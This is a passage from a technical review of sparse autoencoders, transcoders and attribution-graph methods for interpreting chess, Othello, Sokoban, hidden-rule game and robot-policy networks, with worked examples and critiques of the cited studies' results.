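Nobody has a complete list of the features a network uses, so it is hard to tell how many of them an SAE has found. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this with games, where a program can check facts such as "there is a knight on f3". They studied two eight-layer transformers with 512 numbers per layer. One had learned to predict the text of 16 million human chess games, and the other had learned to predict moves in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Neither network was trained with reinforcement learning.

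The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. All of them used the output of layer 6, where linear probes were already known to work well, so the benchmark cannot show whether later layers are harder to interpret. The main list of facts had one entry for each kind of piece on each square, or 768 for chess.

The first measure, coverage, finds the single SAE feature that best detects each fact and averages the results. The score for each fact is

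F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature's precision for a fact is the share of its activations in which the fact is true, and its recall is the share of positions with that fact in which the feature is active. The second measure, board reconstruction, combines many features. It predicts that a fact is true whenever any feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for that fact is active, then scores the resulting board.

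| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The large gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features are more specific than the facts on the list. Suppose a feature is active only when a knight on f3 stands beside a castled king. It might have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.3 for the knight, which gives an F1 of 0.46. Several such features, each for a different arrangement, could together still detect most knights on f3.

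SAEs did not match linear probes on either measure, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations. The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because each probe trains on labels and can weigh all 512 numbers, while the reconstruction rule depends only on whether any precise feature is active. The team warns that another rule could give quite different results. Still, someone who relied on these features would have missed facts that the network clearly represents. In AlphaZero's late layers, many useful labels may be missing, and without them researchers could not train probes to find what the SAE had missed.

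The benchmark also showed that the usual measures of SAE quality can miss improvements. Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 features improved the board measures, but the number of active features and the network's accuracy with reconstructed activations showed no improvement. The comparison did not include TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, so its results show how some SAEs performed in 2024 and don't establish a limit on the method.

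### An Othello network, layer by layer

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs and linear probes to all eight layers of a similar Othello network. This network was also trained to predict moves in random legal games, where strategy doesn't help. Probes for the colour of each disc became more accurate with depth. The SAE features that best predicted disc colours were concentrated on the edges and corners of the board in layer 1 and included more of the centre in layers 2 and 4.

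The team also looked for features related to stable discs, which the opponent can't flip for the rest of the game. For each feature and square, they used AUROC to measure how well the feature's activity separated stable discs from the rest. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The table gives the number of listed feature-square pairs with an AUROC above 0.8.

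| Layer | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 | 33 |
| 3 | 46 | 32 |
| 4 | 47 | 44 |
| 5 | 18 | 26 |
| 6 | 16 | 14 |
| 7 | 6 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 17 |

Du and colleagues say that the later layers don't appear to learn stability. The number of combinations clearly declines in the first run, but in the second run it is about the same in layer 8 as in layer 1. The team searched only for particular concepts, so the decline doesn't mean that late features in general are harder to interpret. Stability has no bearing on which moves are legal, so representing it may be of little use in the late layers.

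The definition of stability is questionable too. The program counts an occupied edge square as stable if it touches a stable square, even if the two discs differ in colour. But if White holds a corner and Black holds the square next to it, White can still flip Black's disc by placing one on its far side. Some features may therefore detect occupied corners and edges rather than stability, a possibility the team partly acknowledges.

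### Pairs of lines in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, whose weights are public, is a closer comparison to AlphaZero because it learns by reinforcement from self-play. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) combines an SAE with Schut and colleagues' idea of comparing better and worse lines of play.

Each pair of lines starts from the same root position, s₀. Poupart chose the moves using the network's own outputs, without a full tree search, and drew the weaker line from the moves that remained after excluding the best one. The "optimal" line is therefore the one the network rates highest at first sight, which a search might reject. The SAE receives the root's activation joined to an activation from t moves later:

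h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(sₜ⁺)] for the better line

h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(sₜ⁻)] for the weaker line

Poupart divides the dictionary into common features c and differentiating features d, and adds a contrastive term to the loss:

Σ|c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ d⁺d⁻

The first sum is zero when every common feature has the same strength in both lines. The second is zero when no differentiating feature is active in both. For example, a differentiating feature with strengths 2 and 0 adds nothing to the second sum, while one with strengths 2 and 1 adds 2. Setting every d to zero would also make the second sum zero, but then the SAE could not reconstruct the difference between the lines. A third term requires the common features to reconstruct the root's activation, and a fourth requires a linear probe on the differentiating features to distinguish the better line from the weaker one.

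The SAE treats each square as a separate sample, as the matrix factorisation did. Its dictionary has 2,048 features, of which 73 are active on average. Interpreting a single square would therefore involve about twice as many features as the 36 factors that McGrath and colleagues used for a whole block, and those features would still explain only 81% of the variance.

### Did the split work?

If the common and differentiating features work as intended, only the differentiating ones should indicate which line is better. Poupart tested this with linear probes on unseen samples.

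| Features given to the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differentiating | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Both | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

According to the paper's text, the common features performed better, but the table shows the opposite. If the two kinds of line are equally common, guessing would give an F1 of 0.5, so neither set does well. One square may carry little information about the quality of a whole line, which could explain the low scores but not why the common features do almost as well as the differentiating ones. Their similar scores are fairly strong evidence that the split was incomplete.

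Other checks found features of little interest. Of the common features, 153 were active on less than 0.1% of samples. Some features responded to almost every square in one line and nothing elsewhere, like an entry in a lookup table. Another was active mostly on the square a1, whatever the position. Such features can lower the reconstruction error without representing a more general chess concept.

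Poupart also grouped the samples twice, once by their common features and once by their differentiating ones. The two groupings were almost unrelated, so the two halves of the dictionary seem to contain different information. But both groupings were about equally specific to particular squares and lines, which gives little support to the idea that one half represents the root position and the other represents plans.

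Two features looked more promising. One appeared to concern protecting pieces, and the other threats by rooks. Poupart acknowledges that these examples are cherry-picked, so they show that readable features exist but not how common they are.

To avoid inspecting the whole dictionary by hand, Poupart arranged the features in a tree using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar groups. Features that were active on similar samples formed clusters, though many features belonged to none. Comparing the features' decoder directions gave no useful grouping. The tree helps a researcher find related features, but it has no chess labels, so a person still has to work out what the features in each branch have in common. Features that are active together can also affect the network's move in different ways.

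### Depth in Leela

Poupart does not state which layer the contrastive SAE uses. A separate experiment trained ordinary SAEs at different depths of a ten-layer Leela network, using four checkpoints of increasing strength. The number of active features tended to rise with depth and was lower in stronger checkpoints. A late-layer activation that takes more features to describe would be harder to interpret, even if each feature had a clear meaning.

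The scale of the activations could also produce this pattern. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the L1 penalty by only 10, so at the same λ the penalty is ten times weaker relative to the error and more features stay active. Activations in a residual network can grow with depth because each block adds its output to its input. Poupart notes that activation amplitude differs between layers and that the conclusions require care.

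A better comparison would rescale every layer's activations to the same average size, then count the features needed to explain the same share of variance. It would also have chess players name features from each depth without knowing which layer they came from, because the number of active features is a weak indicator of whether people can understand them. A 2026 study of Leela uses transcoders, which reproduce a layer's output from its input, to investigate late features through the earlier ones that produce them.

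### An agent that has to infer a rule

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a much simpler task. In the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), the agent sees nine objects and puts them one at a time into four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule that the agent never sees. Here there were two possible rules:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
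|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The two rules assign every shape to different buckets, so an agent that tries either rule's bucket learns the rule from the first response. An ideal agent guesses wrong half the time on its first move and makes no other mistakes. In recorded games, the trained agent often followed this strategy, trying one rule and switching if it was rejected.

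The agent was a six-layer transformer that first learned to produce valid moves by imitating examples from a program. Tan and colleagues then trained it for 10,000 games with advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected. They froze the weights before recording activations, so the agent's adjustments within a game came from its record of earlier moves and responses.

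The team's SAE has to reproduce the agent's action scores as well as its activations. These scores, or logits, are the numbers that the agent converts into action probabilities. With z for the feature strengths, the loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + βΣzᵢ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

where h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, ℓ is the list of action scores and G is a linear function that the SAE learns. The team set α to 0.1.

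The extra term makes the SAE less likely to discard small activations that affect what the agent does. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and one action score is 10x₁ + 0.1x₂. If G uses those same weights, an error of 0.1 in x₁ adds 0.01 to the reconstruction error and another 0.1 through the action score. The same error in x₂ adds 0.01 to the reconstruction error and almost nothing through the action score. The error in x₁ therefore adds about 11 times as much to the total loss. Hilton and colleagues had a similar aim when they factorised attributions instead of activations in CoinRun.

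This can also distort the features. An intermediate result that matters for later decisions may have little effect on the current scores, so training does less to make the SAE represent it accurately. Several separate reasons for the same move could also end up in one feature, because G needs only their combined effect.

Xiao and Wilson show in artificial data that the effect can be positive or negative. They hid 16 features in eight dimensions and used an output layer that amplified some directions 100 times more than others. They measured recovery by the average similarity between learned and true directions, where 1 is perfect. If the features were sparse before this scaling, SAEs trained with the scaling removed reached 0.84 and SAEs trained on the scaled outputs reached 0.50. If the features were sparse after the scaling, training on the scaled outputs gave 0.84 and removing the scaling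 gave 0.48. They did not study GOHR, and the GOHR loss also includes an ordinary reconstruction term. But their results give no reason to assume that fitting action scores brings an SAE closer to the network's own features.

### What the GOHR features detect

Tan and colleagues tested whether the features detected the shape and bucket that the agent chose. For each of these eight concepts, they selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8 and counted the concept as detected when any of those features was active.

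| Concepts | Recall | Precision of the combined group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The group of features activated on every choice of bucket, but nearly half of its activations were false positives. Combining features this way can greatly reduce precision. For example, if five features each activate on the same eight correct decisions and on two incorrect ones that differ for each feature, each has a precision of 0.8. The group activates on 18 decisions, of which only 8 are correct, so its precision is 0.44.

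The extra loss term makes the results for buckets less surprising. The SAE learned to reproduce the action scores, and the chosen bucket is part of the action, so the term almost directly encourages features that reveal the bucket. Setting α to zero and repeating the test would show how many of these features arise without the term.

One feature responds when the agent successfully puts squares in bucket 2, which is correct only under rule 1. This could mean that the agent has inferred the hidden rule, or the feature could simply represent that action. A feature that distinguished the two rules across all four shapes, before the agent chose a bucket, would be better evidence that the agent had inferred the rule.

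Tan and colleagues do not name the layer they analysed or compare layers, so their study does not show whether the agent's late layers are harder to interpret. It does show that SAE features can correspond to recognisable decisions in a small network trained partly by reinforcement learning, although they acknowledge that the task had only two closely related rules.

### Robots and the problem of labels

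Vision-language-action (VLA) policies turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The two policies in the studies below, OpenVLA and π0.5, learned mainly by imitating recorded robot demonstrations. The results are therefore evidence of how useful SAEs are for networks that act, but not direct evidence of what networks learn through reinforcement learning.

No tool scores a robot's state for dozens of concepts the way Stockfish scores a chess position. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used success and failure as the labels. They ran 500 attempts with a version of OpenVLA adapted to ten simulated household tasks, and trained a TopK SAE on its first layer (layer 0). One feature was especially closely related to failure, since 29 of the 30 attempts where it was most active failed. In several of these attempts, the robot had stopped near the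 object it was supposed to move.

Rogers and colleagues also estimated when each failure became unavoidable by restarting the simulator from saved moments. Before that point, a predictor using SAE features separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for one using raw activations. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this is not clear evidence that the SAE helped. The scores may also partly reflect which task was being attempted, because OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task and only 12% at another. The study covers only layer 0, so it provides no comparison with later layers.

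Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, named features using labels from the simulator, such as whether the gripper holds an object or is about to close. They named a feature only if it matched one of these labels with high precision, then checked the name on new attempts. In layer 20 of OpenVLA, holding a feature at a high value moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, the features moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction, so a name that correctly predicts when a feature is active can still be wrong about its effect.

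The named features detected π0.5's failures in simulation with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activation. Explaining failures was much harder. A language model that described failures from the record of features identified the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Ahmed and colleagues analysed π0.5 at layers 7, 11 and 15 but did not establish that features become less readable with depth.

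A third approach finds labels in the robot's movement. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) approximated each path of the robot's hand with as few straight segments as possible. The points where segments meet often correspond to events such as reaching an object or releasing it. They grouped similar events and looked for features whose activity spiked or changed level at those moments. The method misses events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping.

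The features were tested by setting them to zero one at a time. At OpenVLA's last layer, layer 31, removing each of the five features most closely tied to events lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Removing features with high average activity lowered it to about 64%, and removing random features had almost no effect. The timing of a feature's activity was therefore a better guide to its importance than the average strength of that activity.

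The results for π0.5 were less specific. Removing single features from the part that processes images and language changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points. In the part that produces movements, removing one top-ranked feature usually reduced success to nearly zero, whether or not the team had selected it for its relation to events. These features are clearly important, but the test gives little evidence of what they represent.

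Jin and colleagues also replaced whole activations with the SAE's reconstructions. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never succeeded. Small reconstruction errors can change the chosen movements and accumulate over time. At layer 31, the last layer, the SAE explained 99.5% of the variance, and the robot succeeded in 34.8% of attempts. This layer was the easiest of the four tested to replace, probably because no later layers could amplify the errors. The team did not measure whether people found the last layer's features easier to understand.

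## Explaining a late feature by the earlier features that produce it

A late feature may be hard to name because it combines many earlier results. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* therefore calls for methods that relate complex late factors to early ones that people already understand.

In block 1, one channel on the square e4 is most active when the opponent has a light-squared bishop in the centre. In later blocks, its activity covaries with an opposing pawn on e4, and by the last blocks with a knight on c3 that attacks e4. Covariance shows this shift, but a method that explains late features must also identify which earlier channels caused it.

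### Replacing layers with sparse models

A transcoder is a sparse model trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. While a sparse autoencoder describes one point in the network, a transcoder imitates the step from one point to the next, so it can stand in for the layer. One common form is

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where x is the layer's input, z is the list of feature strengths and ŷ approximates the layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes each feature by two vectors. The encoder vector, a row of W_E, determines which inputs activate the feature. The decoder vector, a column of W_D, is what the feature adds to the output when it is active.

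Researchers developed transcoders for the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) in transformers. An MLP processes each token separately, and in a chess transformer each token is usually a square. AlphaZero's blocks use convolutions instead, but one could train a transcoder to imitate the correction g(z) that a block adds. This transcoder would also need input from nearby squares.

Transformers move information between squares using attention. An attention head computes a weight A_ij for every pair of squares, and its output at square i is the sum of the values from all squares j, each multiplied by A_ij. A single head can do several unrelated jobs, and several heads can share one job.

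*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates these jobs by replacing the original attention heads with Lorsa, which has thousands of small heads that each write along only one direction. Lorsa keeps only the strongest few heads at each position. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads.

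The strength of a Lorsa unit at square i is

z_i = Σ A_ij v_j

where v_j is the single number that the unit reads from square j. Each term of the sum belongs to one source square. If a unit has a strength of 3 on h7, and 2.7 of that comes from d3, the unit is mainly carrying information from d3 to h7. The sum does not explain why attention connected those two squares. The weights A_ij come from a separate calculation, which many Lorsa units share, and He and colleagues regard this as a significant limitation.

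### From features to a graph

In a residual network, a layer's input contains the sum of what earlier layers have written. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is therefore

contribution = strength of earlier feature × (its decoder vector · later feature's encoder vector)

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the product of the two vectors is the same for every input, while the strength depends on the position.

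Suppose a late feature on h7 indicates that White can deliver checkmate there. Its encoder vector is (1, 1, −1) and its constant is −1. An earlier layer has three active features, for which the transcoder returns

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.5, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 2) = (2.5, 1, 1)

The real layer returned (2.7, 1.1, 0.9), so the reconstruction error is (0.2, 0.1, −0.1).

| Source | Strength | Decoder vector · encoder vector | Contribution |
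|---|---|---|---|
| White's queen attacks h7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| White's bishop supports the queen | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Black's rook defends h7 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.4 |
| Constant | | | −1 |
| Total | | | 1.9 |

In a second position, the rook's feature might have a strength of 2 and so contribute −4. If nothing else changed, the total would be −1.1, so the late feature would be inactive.

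The error can also determine whether the late feature is active. If the constant were −2.7 instead of −1, the three named features would leave the total in the first position at −0.2, and only the error would raise it above zero. The late feature would then be active because of a contribution that no transcoder feature accounts for.

Repeating the calculation for every active feature produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the inputs, the active features, the errors and the outputs, and its edges are the contributions. The sums are exact only under certain conditions. To meet them in language models, the usual procedure, described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), adds each reconstruction error back and fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one input. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that input, but not on others.

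Most graphs explain an output, such as the next word. *DifFRACT* (2026) instead starts from a single feature in an image-generating network and works backwards through what contributed to it. Explaining an unnamed late chess factor requires this kind of graph.

### The Leela study

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced features through BT4, a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero network. BT4 plays well without search, solving 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles from its move probabilities alone.

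Lin and colleagues describe Leela as trained by reinforcement learning from self-play. But *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that an earlier Leela transformer was trained by supervised learning on search results from an older model. If BT4 was trained the same way, it is less directly comparable to AlphaZero than it seems.

The team trained a transcoder for the MLP and a Lorsa for the attention in every layer, making 30 replacements in all. Each has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. For every replacement, the average size of the error was less than 30% of the average size of the output, and the explained variance was above 60%. The attention replacements explained less variance in the middle layers.

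These figures describe each replacement on its own. Lin and colleagues do not report how well BT4 plays with all 30 replacements in place. High explained variance would not guarantee good play, as Jin and colleagues' robot study showed.

Lin and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because they measure effects in the original network instead of calculating them from encoder and decoder vectors. To remove a feature with strength a and decoder vector w, they change the activation h to

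h + αaw, with α = −1

and run the rest of BT4 as usual. They record the change in a move's probability and the percentage change in each later feature. They keep the 200 features with the largest effect on the move, connect those that change one another by more than 10%, and group related features by hand. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

Reconstruction errors don't distort the rest of the run, and attention can change. But an edge in this graph measures a total effect. If A strengthens B and B strengthens C, removing A also weakens C, so A and C can be connected even if C gets no direct input from A. The graph also has no nodes for whatever the replacements failed to reconstruct.

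### Are the features readable?

Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's MLP neurons 2.05. The team also tested some of its labels with simple programs.

| Layer | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Queen exchange | 74.6% | 49.5% |
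| 13 | Queen or rook checkmate target | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| 14 | Square the chosen move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| 14 | Square the chosen move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| 14 | Position with a high value | 89.9% | 41.6% |

Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 14 is the last. Some late features in BT4 have simple descriptions, though the team selected these examples and did not estimate how common such features are. With a recall of 1.7%, the feature is active on very few starting squares, so "starting square" is too broad a description. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which a network or its sparse replacement divides a human concept into narrower ones.

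### A missed checkmate

In the main example, White can checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives to capturing the knight on g7 with a pawn. It gives 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. BT4 solves nearly all mate-in-one puzzles, so this failure is unusual.

The checkmate depends on White's bishop on d3, which protects the queen when it lands on h7, and on the knight on g7, which blocks Black's rook on f7 from recapturing.

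The pathway begins with a layer 0 feature that marks the squares Black's rook covers along its rank. This feature is active on g7 but not on h7. In layer 1, other features on h7 respond to the knight blocking the rook and to a queen check near the king. Three attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Layer 8 has a feature for squares the queen can target, and layer 13 has the feature labelled "checkmate target". The policy head computes the move's score from its starting and destination squares.

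Lin and colleagues tested parts of this account by editing BT4's activations.

| Intervention | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the link from d3 to h7 in the three bishop features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those three features | 0.7% |
| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the own-pawn feature on g2 | 90.6% |

Cutting the three bishop links lowers the move's probability by about five percentage points, so BT4 uses them, but most of the probability remains. The team suggests that other layers carry similar information, which is plausible because the three features have very similar decoder vectors. The drop to 0.7% is harder to interpret because subtracting a feature twice removes it and then pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The drop shows that this direction affects the move's probability, but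 not that the three features normally contribute the missing 28 points.

Copying the rook feature tests the whole path better, because it changes one thing in layer 0 and the team can trace the effects. Activations for the blocked rook, the queen check and the queen's target on h7 all fall to zero, and the checkmate feature in layer 13 falls by 31.5%. The rook feature, which is early and has a clear meaning, therefore accounts for part of the late checkmate feature.

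The other 68.5% may be a sign that the late feature is mislabeled. If Black's rook defended h7, the queen's capture there would still be check but no longer mate, so a checkmate feature should disappear while a check feature should remain. The program that tested the label also looked for squares where the queen or rook could give check, not checkmate. "Check target" therefore seems a better label, although the copied feature may not have overridden everything else BT4 had computed about h7.

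### Why did BT4 hesitate?

The explanation of the failure itself is weaker. Removing White's pawn on g2 from the board raises the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%, and removing the layer 0 feature for that pawn has almost the same effect, so something about this pawn is clearly responsible. Lin and colleagues propose that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and removing its feature weakens a later queen-exchange feature by 37%. They infer that BT4 then treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it.

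But the capture on d7 is also a queen move, and removing the pawn feature lowers its probability from 26.1% to 0.28%. A general preference for moving the queen should have raised the probability of both moves.

The proposed intermediate steps also have small effects. Steering the queen-exchange feature down by twice its strength adds only 3.6 percentage points to the checkmate's probability, whereas removing the pawn feature adds 62. The team also suggests that without the pawn, BT4 represents a threat on g7, which makes the pawn capture there less likely. Copying the threat feature to g7 lowers that move's probability by 3.2 points, but removing the pawn feature lowers it by almost 35. Effects on probabilities aren't simply additive, and several small causes could combine. Still, although the trace identifies the pawn feature as the starting point, it doesn't explain most of how that feature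 affects the output.

### Comparing pathways

Lin and colleagues also introduce measures that compare the pathways for BT4's two most likely moves. Path overlap takes the 100 most influential features for each move and divides the number they share by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. If the sets share 13 features, the overlap is 13/187, or about 7%.

| Positions | Mean path overlap |
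|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| BT4 strongly prefers one move | 1.63% |
| The two moves have similar probabilities | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

Path cohesion is the average effect of earlier features on later ones within a pathway, and path coupling is the average effect between pathways. When BT4 strongly prefers one move, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. The team concludes that BT4 considers candidate moves largely in parallel.

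The figures for these confident positions may exaggerate the separation. The team counts a position as confident when the two moves' probabilities differ by at least 80 percentage points, so the second move has a probability of at most 10%. Elsewhere, the team says it focuses on moves above 25% because less likely moves are noisier. If noise partly determines the 100 features for the second move, fewer of them will also appear in the first move's pathway.

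The move-square contribution ratio is the share of the features' total effect that comes from the move's starting and destination squares. It rises with depth and must approach 1 in the last layer, because the policy head uses only those two squares to score a move. The gradual rise still suggests naming late features by what they contribute to particular moves instead of treating them as descriptions of their squares.

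Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one network, that language models could not reliably label the features, and that some features remain unexplained. They also report an impression, which they did not measure, that many features are easier to interpret within a pathway than alone. If correct, this would support the AlphaZero team's suggestion that late factors are hard to interpret without earlier ones. A direct test would give chess players the same late features with and without their pathways and compare how well the players' labels predict the features' activity in new positions.

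### Reading the weights of a Sokoban network

Explaining a sufficiently simple network may not require replacement layers. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network learned by reinforcement, without a search program or a model of the rules. It has three recurrent layers, applied three times before each move, and 96 channels, each covering the whole board.

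Many of these channels already have a clear meaning. If a "box right" channel is active on a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. They identified 59 that represent planned movements of the boxes or the player, and 16 others that represent the next move or the positions of objects. They could not label the remaining 21.

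To test the grouping, they repeatedly erased what channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the share solved by 41.3%.

The network forms a plan through the weights between its channels. Input weights activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Other weights, which the team calls plan extension kernels, copy that activity one square further along, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the path, so a route that hits a wall fades and another can replace it. When two directions compete on one square, negative weights between their channels let the stronger direction suppress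 the weaker one.

Interventions support this account. When the team removed the weights between the channels of two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Forcing the negative activity to be positive stopped the neighbouring part of a plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store long-term plans, but in only 48.9% for channels that store short-term plans.

The team can trace one late feature, the next move, almost completely. Channels for the boxes' paths feed channels for the player's path. Another set of channels isolates the part of that path on the player's current square, and a final set spreads the result over the whole board for the output layers to use. Editing this final set made the network choose a different move in 99.7% of tests.

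This explanation comes from the weights, so it applies to every puzzle and predicts what happens on larger boards. If each step multiplied a plan's activity by 0.8, only 11% would remain after ten squares. Strengthening the weights by a factor of 1.2 would raise the multiplier to 0.96 and leave 66%. The real network is more complicated, but strengthening its weights did let it solve puzzles on boards of up to 40 × 40 squares after training only on 10 × 10 boards. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked on the largest board, but its appendix shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at that strength.

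The team found similar channels and extension weights in four more networks trained from different starting points. They still can't explain when the network switches between boxes, or why slightly moving an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan. AlphaZero would be harder to explain this way because it has far more channels, with different weights in every block, and because Sokoban plans can be represented unusually directly, as arrows on a grid.

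### Where tracing breaks down

Reconstruction errors may accumulate along a trace. Suppose named features account for 90% of the influence at each step, and errors account for the rest. Named features would then account for 59% of the influence after five steps (0.9⁵) and 23% after 14. The real loss could be smaller, because residual connections let information skip layers. The Leela study measured the error from each replacement separately, so its results don't show how large the loss is along a whole trace.

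Language model researchers do measure this for whole graphs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses replacement and completeness scores, which rise as more of the influence passes through features instead of opaque error nodes. But larger graphs can score higher because of their size. One of the four designs tested had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 active features per token instead of 360, giving influence more paths through features.

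Better tools may not remove the errors either. In language models, He and colleagues found that Lorsa's errors tend to point in the same direction as those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same attention layer. If both methods miss some of the same things, comparing them could make an explanation look more complete than it is.

Even an accurate graph can be too large to read. With 30 replacements, 64 squares and 30 active features per square, a single chess position has 57,600 active features in BT4. Lin and colleagues keep 200 of these, about 0.35%, which could still have nearly 20,000 connections before pruning. Removing the other features and checking whether BT4 still prefers the same move would show how much the smaller graph leaves out.

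People also have to decide which features belong together. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes clustering to reduce this work. But a group label such as "attack on the king" can hide the differences that determine a move.

The earlier features may also be unexplained. This is less of a problem at the start of BT4, where features detect individual pieces, than in the middle layers, where tactical labels are less precise. If a late feature depends on ten middle-layer features that nobody can name, the graph shows its causes but doesn't make it understandable.

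Transcoder features may also be too unstable to serve as causes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for language models. A substantial fraction of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons in the original network. The others varied more between training runs and had no stable counterpart in the MLP. This result may not carry over to BT4, because the chess players found its transcoder features much more consistent than its neurons. Training a second set of transcoders for BT4 and tracing the missed checkmate again would show whether the same causes reappear.

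## Explaining a late feature by its effect on the move and the value

Tracing a late feature back to the pieces on the board can mean going through more than a dozen layers, and some of the features along the way may have no name. The path forward to the output is much shorter, because only the policy head and the value head come after AlphaZero's last block. A feature in that block can therefore affect only the move scores and the value estimate.

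A late feature's effect may also be easier to describe than the positions that activate it. Suppose a feature raises the score of a rook retreat whenever retreating is the best defence. The positions that activate it might involve pins, back-rank threats or loose pawns, and a chess player could fail to see what they have in common, but the effect on the rook's moves would be the same every time. BT4's last layer has a feature that is easy to describe this way, because it is active on the square where the most likely move ends.

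### From scores to probabilities

The policy head gives each legal move a score s, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = e^s(a) / (sum of e^s(b) over all legal moves b)

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and steering along a feature's direction changes their scores from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 2, 0).

| Move | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
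|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Steering lowers A's score, raises B's and does not change C's. C still becomes slightly less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Someone who looked only at probabilities might wrongly conclude that the feature discourages C. Looking only at scores can mislead too, since adding 1 to all three would change every score without changing any probability. Comparing the differences between scores avoids both problems. Here B goes from 1 point behind A to 0.5 ahead.

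The checkmate that BT4 missed is a real example. When Lin and colleagues removed the feature for White's pawn on g2, the scores of the three leading moves changed.

| Move | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 2.04 | 3.53 | +1.49 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 | −3.05 |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | −4.19 |

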